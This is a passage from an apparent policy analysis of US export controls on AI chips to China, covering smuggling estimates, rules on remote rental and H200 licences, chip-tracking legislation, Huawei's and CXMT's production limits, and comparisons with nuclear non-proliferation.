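Epoch AI's median from this side was only about 530,000, apparently because the researchers also discounted individual cases. For example, they assumed that as little as half of the Super Micro servers had gone to China, and they allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips had.

To estimate the resale side, the researchers multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. They used a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025. They generally assumed that each seller handled between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and allowed more during the H20 ban. They then added some chips for buyers who arranged their own smuggling, which gave a median of about 700,000 chips and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

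A simple calculation turns the combined estimate into a share of China's computing power. Epoch AI says that the alleged cases, at nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself:

legal and domestic supply ≈ 300,000 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 million

smuggled share ≈ 660,000 ÷ (660,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 35 percent

Smuggled chips would be about 19 percent of the total at the bottom of the range and about 57 percent at the top, where smuggling would be China's main source of AI chips. These shares are calculated as if the 1.2 million were exact, although it is an estimate. They are also based only on the chips' speed at 8-bit operations and exclude anything that Chinese companies rent abroad.

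The detection rate matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI gives its range as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. It chose the middle value partly by analogy with other crimes, saying that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. Nobody has the data to tell whether smugglers who move servers through several countries are easier or harder to catch than tax evaders.

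The alleged total also depends on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents. If Megaspeed could show that its missing processors were in another data centre outside China, the total would fall by about 40 percent.

Combining the two estimates may also make the result look more certain than it is. Averaging them narrowed the range, which is reasonable if their errors are unrelated. But some of the same brokers appear in both sets of evidence, and both rely on the same few newspapers. A wider range would probably be fairer.

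Two earlier estimates are lower but similar in size. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the trade for 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk used that work to estimate it for 2025.

| Year | Earlier estimates, median H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, median H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
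| Both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

The similarity between the estimates is weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. The upward trend in smuggling is more convincing. By Epoch AI's count, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their combined computing power tripled because smugglers had begun to supply Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each as powerful as two or more H100s.

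Part of the growth in smuggling came from the controls. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips in China between April and July 2025, when Chinese companies could not legally buy even the H20. A stricter rule can increase smuggling and still reduce the total number of chips that China receives. Whether the total fell in this case depends on how many of the lost H20s the smugglers replaced.

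### Renting chips in other countries

A company in China can train an AI model by renting time on chips in a data centre abroad and sending its instructions over the internet. No chip crosses China's border, so customs checks cannot detect this.

For years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that such rentals "would not be subject to" the export regulations, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as BIS tightened limits on sales to China. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* attributes much of this demand to data centres that served Chinese customers, and some to smuggling.

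The May 2026 guidance covered chips that Chinese companies bought for their own sites abroad. It did not stop them from renting chips, and it allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using the chips they had.

The November rule does restrict renting. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and the other countries under American arms embargoes. In H100s, the limit is:

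12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that work as one system, whether physical cables or only digital links connect them. The rule exempts computing for systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those of online shops, if the company reports to BIS.

A chip seller cannot easily find out who rents computing time from a data centre it supplies. BIS therefore expects the seller to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Nuclear catch-all controls also depend on what an exporter knows, but this presumption gives the chip seller a strong reason to ask.

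A data centre that bought its chips legally must still get BIS's authorisation if it later starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. It is too early to know how many will apply or drop their Chinese customers.

BIS also maintains that some of these arrangements were illegal all along. The 2023 rule covered exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now says that this always included chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company remotely used more than half the computing power. Holland & Knight note that BIS is advising companies that read the rule more narrowly to report their own violations. But BIS's earlier advice supported the narrower reading, and WilmerHale add that the agency had urged Congress to give it authority over remote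 access. A company facing a penalty for renting out chips in 2024 would therefore have a serious defence.

The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. There is no good public estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent. If the amount is large, Epoch AI's figures understate what Chinese AI developers can use, and closing foreign data centres to them could matter more than catching smugglers.

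### Licensed sales of the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same processing rating as the H100 but more and faster memory. It is one generation behind the Blackwell chips, which the United States still does not let Nvidia sell in China.

BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It now reviews licence applications case by case, whereas before it presumed that it would refuse them. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China to half the amount the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. The seller must show that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them, and the Chinese buyer must screen its users to exclude prohibited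 ones.

A laboratory in the United States also has to test the chips before they go to China. The chips come from factories in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for the test, and the government can then charge a 25 percent tariff, as *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains.

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data for December 2025 through May 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). Most of the attention went to Nvidia's H200 and a comparable chip from AMD. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu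 and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for about 31 percent of the approved chips, and all are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says have links to China's military.

If exporters had delivered everything, the chips would have had the computing power of at least 880,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025.

But very few of the chips seem to have reached China. By May 2026, Reuters had found that about ten companies had permission to buy the H200, but it had found no deliveries. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were minimal (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)). The committee's data lists large orders for Alibaba, Tencent and other companies as not shipped. Nvidia has since said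 that it no longer sends H200s to China.

The reasons for the gap are less clear. The American conditions made each sale slower and more expensive, and buyers may also have needed approval from the Chinese government, which had restricted imports of the H20 the year before. Some buyers had approvals to order similar quantities from both Nvidia and AMD, and may never have intended to use both approvals in full.

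Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the risks before approving so many chips for companies on the Pentagon's list. The department replied that its January rule had added significant national security requirements. China's supply of computing power in 2026 depends far more on the number of chips delivered than on the number approved, and no one has published a full count of deliveries.

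### Checking where the chips are

BIS can examine a licence application, but it has few ways to find out where a chip is a year later. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to make chips' locations easier to check.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026 but was close to doing so. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the leaders of both chambers and the relevant committees had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Both chambers still had to approve the final package.

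The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose among site inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip itself. Only signals from the chip would provide a frequent check that did not depend on the customer's honesty.

A location signal can work by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that only it could have produced. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

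maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because there is a physical limit to how fast the signal can travel. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. A prompt reply can therefore confirm that a chip is near a server in Malaysia, for example, but a late reply could mean either that the chip is in China or that the connection is bad.

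The chip industry has disagreed about whether such checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not comment on his account. But on 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for American government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, although software that works for cooperative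 customers has not yet been tested against determined smugglers.

Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House version of the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. A company that knew when inspectors were coming could prepare for them. The Commerce Department could fix this when it writes the detailed rules.

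To encourage people inside these companies to come forward, the Senate also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026. It would give informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The House still had to vote on it.

Location checks would probably do more to limit repeated smuggling than to recover lost chips. A seller alerted that a server has been smuggled into China cannot get it back, but can stop the next delivery. American and Singaporean authorities spent many months investigating Megaspeed, and Nvidia had delivered billions of dollars' worth of equipment by the time it stopped selling to the company.

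The checks would not help against renting, because a rented chip stays where the seller sent it. Congress planned to address renting through the AI Overwatch Act, another bill attached to the defence package. The bill contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies and would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

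## How far China can replace foreign AI chips with its own

Chinese companies can design and make AI chips and connect them into large systems, but they cannot make nearly enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest AI chip supplier, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The worst shortage is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Much of Huawei's output so far has contained parts from Taiwan and South Korea.

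An AI chip consists mainly of a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside it and holds the data. Different factories make the two parts, and a packaging company joins them. Software then divides the work among many chips. China has its own suppliers at each step, but some are much further behind their foreign competitors than others.

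### Chip design

Huawei's main chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's newer B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 at 4-bit operations. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of the 950 and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar but offers no more memory speed per dollar.

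Huawei designed two versions of its 950 chip around the memory it could get. When an AI model answers a question, the chip first processes the whole question, which takes a lot of calculation. It then produces the answer piece by piece, which requires constant reading from memory. Huawei sells the 950PR for the first stage and gives it slower memory that is easier to obtain. It saves its scarce fast memory for the 950DT, which is suited to the second stage.

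Other Chinese companies also design AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Alibaba has sold 470,000, Baidu 200,000 and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, 170,000. Most of these chips are much weaker than Huawei's, so companies other than Huawei account for less than a quarter of the computing power of Chinese-designed chips.

### Fabrication at SMIC

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The Taiwanese company TSMC fits about twice as many with the process that Nvidia uses for its latest chips. SMIC cannot buy the machines it needs to catch up, so it uses older machines to print fine patterns in several passes. Each extra pass raises the cost and the chance of a defect.

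Large dies suffer most from defects. If defects fall at random across the silicon, then:

share of dies that work = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area in square millimetres)

Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect rate that leaves 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips working would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. Huawei's main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the same defect rate, the smaller size would raise the share of working dies from about 18 to 35 percent. A wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts dies, would also hold about two-thirds more of the smaller dies. Huawei would get more than three times as many working dies from each wafer, but each finished chip would do less.

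SMIC can probably make enough dies despite these losses. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. SMIC would need only a small share of that capacity to make more than a million Ascend dies.

Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, were more pessimistic about manufacturing. They cited reports that fewer than half of SMIC's dies worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC, though SMIC does not publish its yields. They concluded that SMIC needed state support to cover the cost. Low yields do not rule out large output, because a government that wants chips badly enough can pay for the waste. But fabrication could become the main limit once memory is easier to get.

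### Parts made abroad for Huawei

Huawei's early output depended heavily on foreign factories. American rules barred TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei, but another Chinese company, Sophgo, ordered dies from TSMC that matched Huawei's. TSMC stopped the shipments, reported the matter and said it had followed the rules. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. Each 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs before manufacturing losses.

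Huawei also built up a large stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024, after months of press reports that they were coming, and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between those two dates, out of about 13 million that China obtained in total. A 910C uses eight stacks, so Samsung's shipments that month were enough for about 875,000 chips, more than Huawei made in all of 2025.

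Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026 and the foreign memory by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks some of the memory lasted into 2026. Huawei's production figures for 2024 and 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what China could make with its own parts.

### The memory shortage

CXMT is China's largest maker of the ordinary memory dies that go into HBM, and the fourth largest in the world. But Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had sent samples of an advanced type, HBM3E, to Chinese chip designers and planned limited production by the end of the year. Its reported yield was 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at South Korea's SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

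CXMT made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it has plenty of money to spend on the problem. But its success with ordinary memory may slow its change to HBM, because most of the HBM it makes fails, and it could have used the same wafers to make ordinary memory and sell it at a high profit. Chip buyers are also paying more because of the shortage. Chinese suppliers raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50 percent in two months, largely because memory cost more, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026).

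Huawei is also designing its own memory. In February 2027 it is due to present an HBM design with twice as many data connections in a given area as its Korean competitors' current products, but it is unclear how close the design is to production (Sky News Arabia's *هواوي تكشف عن شريحة ذاكرة جديدة لمنافسة عمالقة الـ AI*). Reports in *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) also link Huawei to memory factories it would run with the Shenzhen company SwaySure, but Huawei denies this. Tom's Hardware found that SwaySure's production line was still under construction, and an analyst told the publication he doubted the line could make HBM.

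China's memory supply should grow quickly. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used this forecast to compare Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM:

gap in computing power = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

On these estimates, Huawei would make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Compared with 2026, memory would limit Huawei less and the weakness of its chips would limit it more.

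### Packaging

Packaging is one of China's strengths, because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for several decades. Huawei now relies on packaging to make up for SMIC's older process. It plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the 950 and the 970, due in 2028, although Epoch AI expects SMIC's transistor density to rise by only about 20 percent. Most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, but a single faulty part can ruin an expensive package.

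Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It has started with phone chips and expects to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Stacking makes the defect problem worse, because both dies have to work. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only 1 or 2 percent of two-layer stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Testing the dies before joining them would reduce the waste.

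Chinese companies can still legally import many of the machines for this work, including some from the Austrian firm EV Group and the Dutch firm Besi. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But the United States restricts the tools that fill the vertical connections with metal, and Huawei would need those tools to make stacks of three or more layers.

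### Chipmaking machines

China depends most on foreign suppliers for lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it cannot sell them to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype that could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

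SMIC uses the previous generation of lithography machines, which work with deep ultraviolet light. Chinese companies can still buy some of these from ASML, and Patel and colleagues say one available model is good enough to make chips like the Ascend if the buyer accepts high costs. A Huawei-backed start-up has built a domestic prototype of an advanced deep-ultraviolet machine. Analysts cited in Tian's *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？*, a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports, think it is several years from matching ASML's machines in volume production.

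Until then, stockpiles of foreign equipment help Chinese chipmakers. Japan and the Netherlands have often matched new American equipment controls about six months late, or not at all, which has given Chinese companies time to place large orders. CXMT bought several years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on a trade blacklist. That had still not happened when Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. It has also created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines.

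### Software

Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is about a decade younger, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia chips.

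Software can affect performance almost as much as the chip does. In a SemiAnalysis test cited by Epoch AI, changing the program that ran a model on the same Nvidia system increased its output nearly fivefold.

Huawei could catch up faster in software than in manufacturing, because no export control prevents its engineers from fixing bugs. Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have a reason to report bugs and help fix them. Huawei's chief chip scientist, Liao Heng, says that Nvidia's CUDA software matters less than it did two years ago. He has an interest in saying so, but newer tools do make it easier to move models between chips.

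Many Chinese companies have used Huawei's chips to run finished models and kept their Nvidia chips for training. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that he expected many of these companies to begin training on Huawei's 950DT systems in 2027 (Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*).

### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei does not publish production figures, and outside estimates vary widely. Bloomberg's figures for 2026, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025), are production plans described by unnamed sources. The other 2026 figures are forecasts.

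| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues (September 2025) | 507,000 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM alone |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 450,000 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Bernstein, a research firm | 450,000 (910B only) | 700,000 | – |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 (910C only) | 600,000 (910C only) |
| US Commerce Department | – | 200,000 | – |

The agreement on about 800,000 chips in 2025 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI relied mainly on SemiAnalysis for the 910C. It chose SemiAnalysis after comparing the available estimates, because its work was the most detailed. The Commerce Department's much lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. Some reports also count dies instead of finished chips, which doubles the total for two-die chips such as the 910C.

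The forecasts for 2026 differ mainly over memory. Epoch AI includes 750,000 950PRs with slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading AI models. It also includes 430,000 910Cs that use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 80,000 950DTs that use smuggled HBM. Its figure for smuggled memory is speculative, because it is inferred from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

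Epoch AI expects Huawei to use about half as much Chinese HBM as SemiAnalysis does. Their forecasts for the number of chips with Chinese HBM are much closer, at 240,000 from Epoch AI and 250,000 to 300,000 from SemiAnalysis. But SemiAnalysis assumed eight stacks of memory per chip, while Epoch AI assumed four. Even Epoch AI's forecast may be too high, because Tom's Hardware found no Chinese company making HBM in volume in late November.

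Huawei's revenue forecast provides another rough check on the figure of 1.5 million chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, the company forecast $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. At 1.5 million chips, that would be an average of $8,000 each, well below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. Huawei may be selling its cheaper chips at very low prices, or it may deliver fewer than 1.5 million.

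### One year's output in H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips can be converted into H100-equivalents by comparing the chips' processing speeds with an H100's. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and an Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion. The 910C doesn't natively support the 8-bit format that Epoch AI uses, so its speed is compared in 16-bit operations. It does 780 to 800 trillion a second, and an H100 does 989 trillion.

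one Ascend 950 = 1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.51 H100-equivalents

one Ascend 910C = 790 ÷ 989 ≈ 0.80 H100-equivalents

| Chip and memory source | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR, slower memory | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C, stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 343,000 |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | about 880,000 |

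Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, so Huawei's share of that would be:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 percent

Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the figure is no higher than 6 percent.

About 43 percent of Huawei's computing power in 2026 would come from chips with foreign HBM, 14 percent from chips with Chinese HBM, and 43 percent from 950PRs, whose slower memory limits what they can do well. Losing the Chinese HBM through a complete failure at CXMT would therefore reduce the total by less than losing the foreign HBM would.

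The conversion also ignores software and memory speed. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Using 0.60 instead of 0.80 for that chip would reduce the total to about 800,000.

### Clusters of weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the company's 910C chips so closely that they can work almost like one machine. Together they do about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly 1.7 times as many as a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. But the system uses nearly four times as much electricity, so each operation takes more than twice the energy.

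Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 systems of linked 910Cs (City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026)). If all were full-sized, they would contain at least 384,000 chips.

The next system links up to 8,192 Ascend 950s, which together have about the same processing speed as 4,100 H100s. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot provide this for thousands of chips, so it connects 64 chips in each rack, 16 racks in each group and eight groups in the whole system. Data traveling between distant chips passes through shared links, which can become congested.

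The system works best if the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Some recent AI models suit it because they are divided into many "experts" that each handle only part of the work. Developers can spread the experts across many chips, so each chip needs less memory, and most messages between chips are tiny. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well the whole system performs.

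Clusters can therefore make better use of the chips Huawei has, but they do not solve the shortage, because every 8,192-chip system takes chips that other customers are waiting for.

### Training with less computing power

Models with experts also need less computing power to train. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. It uses only about 37 billion of them for each piece of text. The number of calculations in training is roughly:

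calculations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × pieces of text

V3 therefore needed about one-eighteenth as many calculations as a model that used all 671 billion parameters every time. The real saving is smaller, because a model that used them all would probably perform better. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of the H800s that Nvidia had made for China.

Such methods reduce the number of chips a company needs for a given model. They do less to help Chinese companies overtake American ones, because American companies can read the same papers and apply the methods to far more chips. Even without export controls, DeepSeek would have had a strong reason to save computing power, because training is expensive everywhere.

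### Whether the controls sped up China's industry

Critics of the controls argue that the United States gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market by shutting out Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips seemed to spread faster as the controls tightened, and that more developers adapted their models to run on those chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 90 percent before the controls to 50 percent by May 2025. The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would have about half of China's high-end market in 2026. Xu believes that Huawei alone now sells more than Nvidia in China, although he gave no figures.

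Cambricon's sales provide more direct evidence. Epoch AI estimates that the company sold about 25,000 of its main AI chip in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025, the year the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20. One customer provided nearly four-fifths of Cambricon's revenue in 2024, but four new large buyers appeared the next year. The timing fits the critics' argument well, but the Chinese government was also pressing companies to buy domestic chips, so American policy does not explain the whole increase.

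The controls are less likely to explain China's original decision to build a chip industry. China set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2017 state plan for AI identified hardware as a weakness. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019. As in India's nuclear programme, the policy of self-reliance came before the main restrictions. However, separate US restrictions on Huawei in May 2019 had already given the company a reason to replace foreign suppliers.

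The controls may still have made China's effort to replace foreign chips larger and harder to reverse. China started a third investment fund in May 2024 and put $2 billion into CXMT. Xu said Huawei could not accept a future in which others decided whether to sell chips to China. He called full self-sufficiency the only way forward for the government, the industry and his company. A company that has planned around this goal is unlikely to abandon it if Nvidia's chips become available again.

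But market share doesn't measure the total supply of chips. Huawei could take the whole Chinese market and still leave its customers with less computing power than they would have had with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. Xu himself says that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand.

A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Chinese suppliers more customers, while bans on memory and chipmaking machines limit how much those suppliers can make. Patel and colleagues estimated that, with enough memory, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. This probably overstates the effect, since Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will find other memory for more than a million additional chips. Patel and colleagues also openly favour tighter controls. But the effect would be large even if Huawei made 1.5 million chips.

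The evidence so far suggests that the controls increased demand for Chinese chips but reduced the number that China could make. This could change as CXMT improves and Huawei's customers help it fix its software. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to hold 86 percent of their home market by 2030, according to Tian. If the forecast is right, Nvidia will have lost most of a very large market, whether or not Huawei's chips have caught up.

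### How far Chinese models lag

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. It puts Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported a gap of four to eight months between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best closed ones. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but this estimate does not measure China's gap separately.

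The short lag is weak evidence of how good Chinese chips are, because Chinese companies have trained most of their leading models on Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to the computing power of about 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Chinese-designed chips provide only about a third of this. The rest comes from chips that companies bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad.

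A second ChinaTalk article reached the same total, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, by estimating how much computing power Chinese models need. This adds little independent support, because the calculation gives a minimum of 558,000 and reaches 2.8 million only by assuming that the chips are in use 20 percent of the time.

The lag does not show that the controls have failed, either. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have been level with American ones or ahead. Chinese developers can also shorten the lag without more chips, by learning from published research and from the answers that American models give. And they may tune a model to do well on the tests that researchers use to measure the lag.

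The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If AI improves twice as fast, a model that is still seven months behind is twice as far behind in what it can do. The comparison also leaves out how many people a company can serve. A developer might train an excellent model with a few thousand chips but lack the hundreds of thousands it needs to serve everyone who wants to use it.

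## Which nuclear lessons apply to AI chips

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Some study the first years after the discovery of fission, and others study deterrence, bodies such as the IAEA, or safety rules for power stations. Several compare chips to enriched uranium because few suppliers can make either.

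Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology and that it spreads as software. Hatz replies that the comparison can help even where the two technologies differ, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is reasonable, but it would justify almost any comparison. A more demanding test is whether the conditions that made a policy work or fail in nuclear trade also exist in the chip trade.

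AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison because suppliers can withhold the plutonium and enriched uranium that weapons need, while AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them and Chinese companies may learn to make them. The history of the centrifuge suggests that nearly the reverse is true. A state with natural uranium can enrich it with a 1960s design, whereas no Chinese company was making advanced memory in volume by late November 2026.

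### How the two trades differ

| Feature | Nuclear goods | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and some outside it | TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and only ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines |
| Hardest step | Making weapons material, with methods that date from the 1940s to the 1960s | Mass-producing advanced chips and memory, with methods that are still improving |
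| Quantity needed | About 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for one weapon | 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model |
| Civil demand | Limited mainly to power, research and medicine | Very large, in almost every industry |
| Detection | A small centrifuge plant is hard to find | A large data centre is easy to find, but a single chip is not |
| Treaty | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with IAEA inspections | None |
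| Terms of sale | Inspection in return for supply | Mostly refusal for China, and licences or reporting for some other countries |

The first two differences favour the chip controls. Many industrial countries could probably have built a basic centrifuge in the 1960s, but Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development.

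Chip controls can also leak far more than nuclear controls and still keep a rival behind. A few hundred centrifuges can matter greatly to a weapons programme, but a few hundred smuggled chips would hardly matter in a contest between countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the world's stock had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s.

Civil demand puts more pressure on chip controls than on nuclear ones, because refusing chip sales upsets some of the world's largest companies and their customers, while refusing a reactor sale upsets only a small industry. The chip controls are also weaker because no treaty obliges other governments to enforce American rules.

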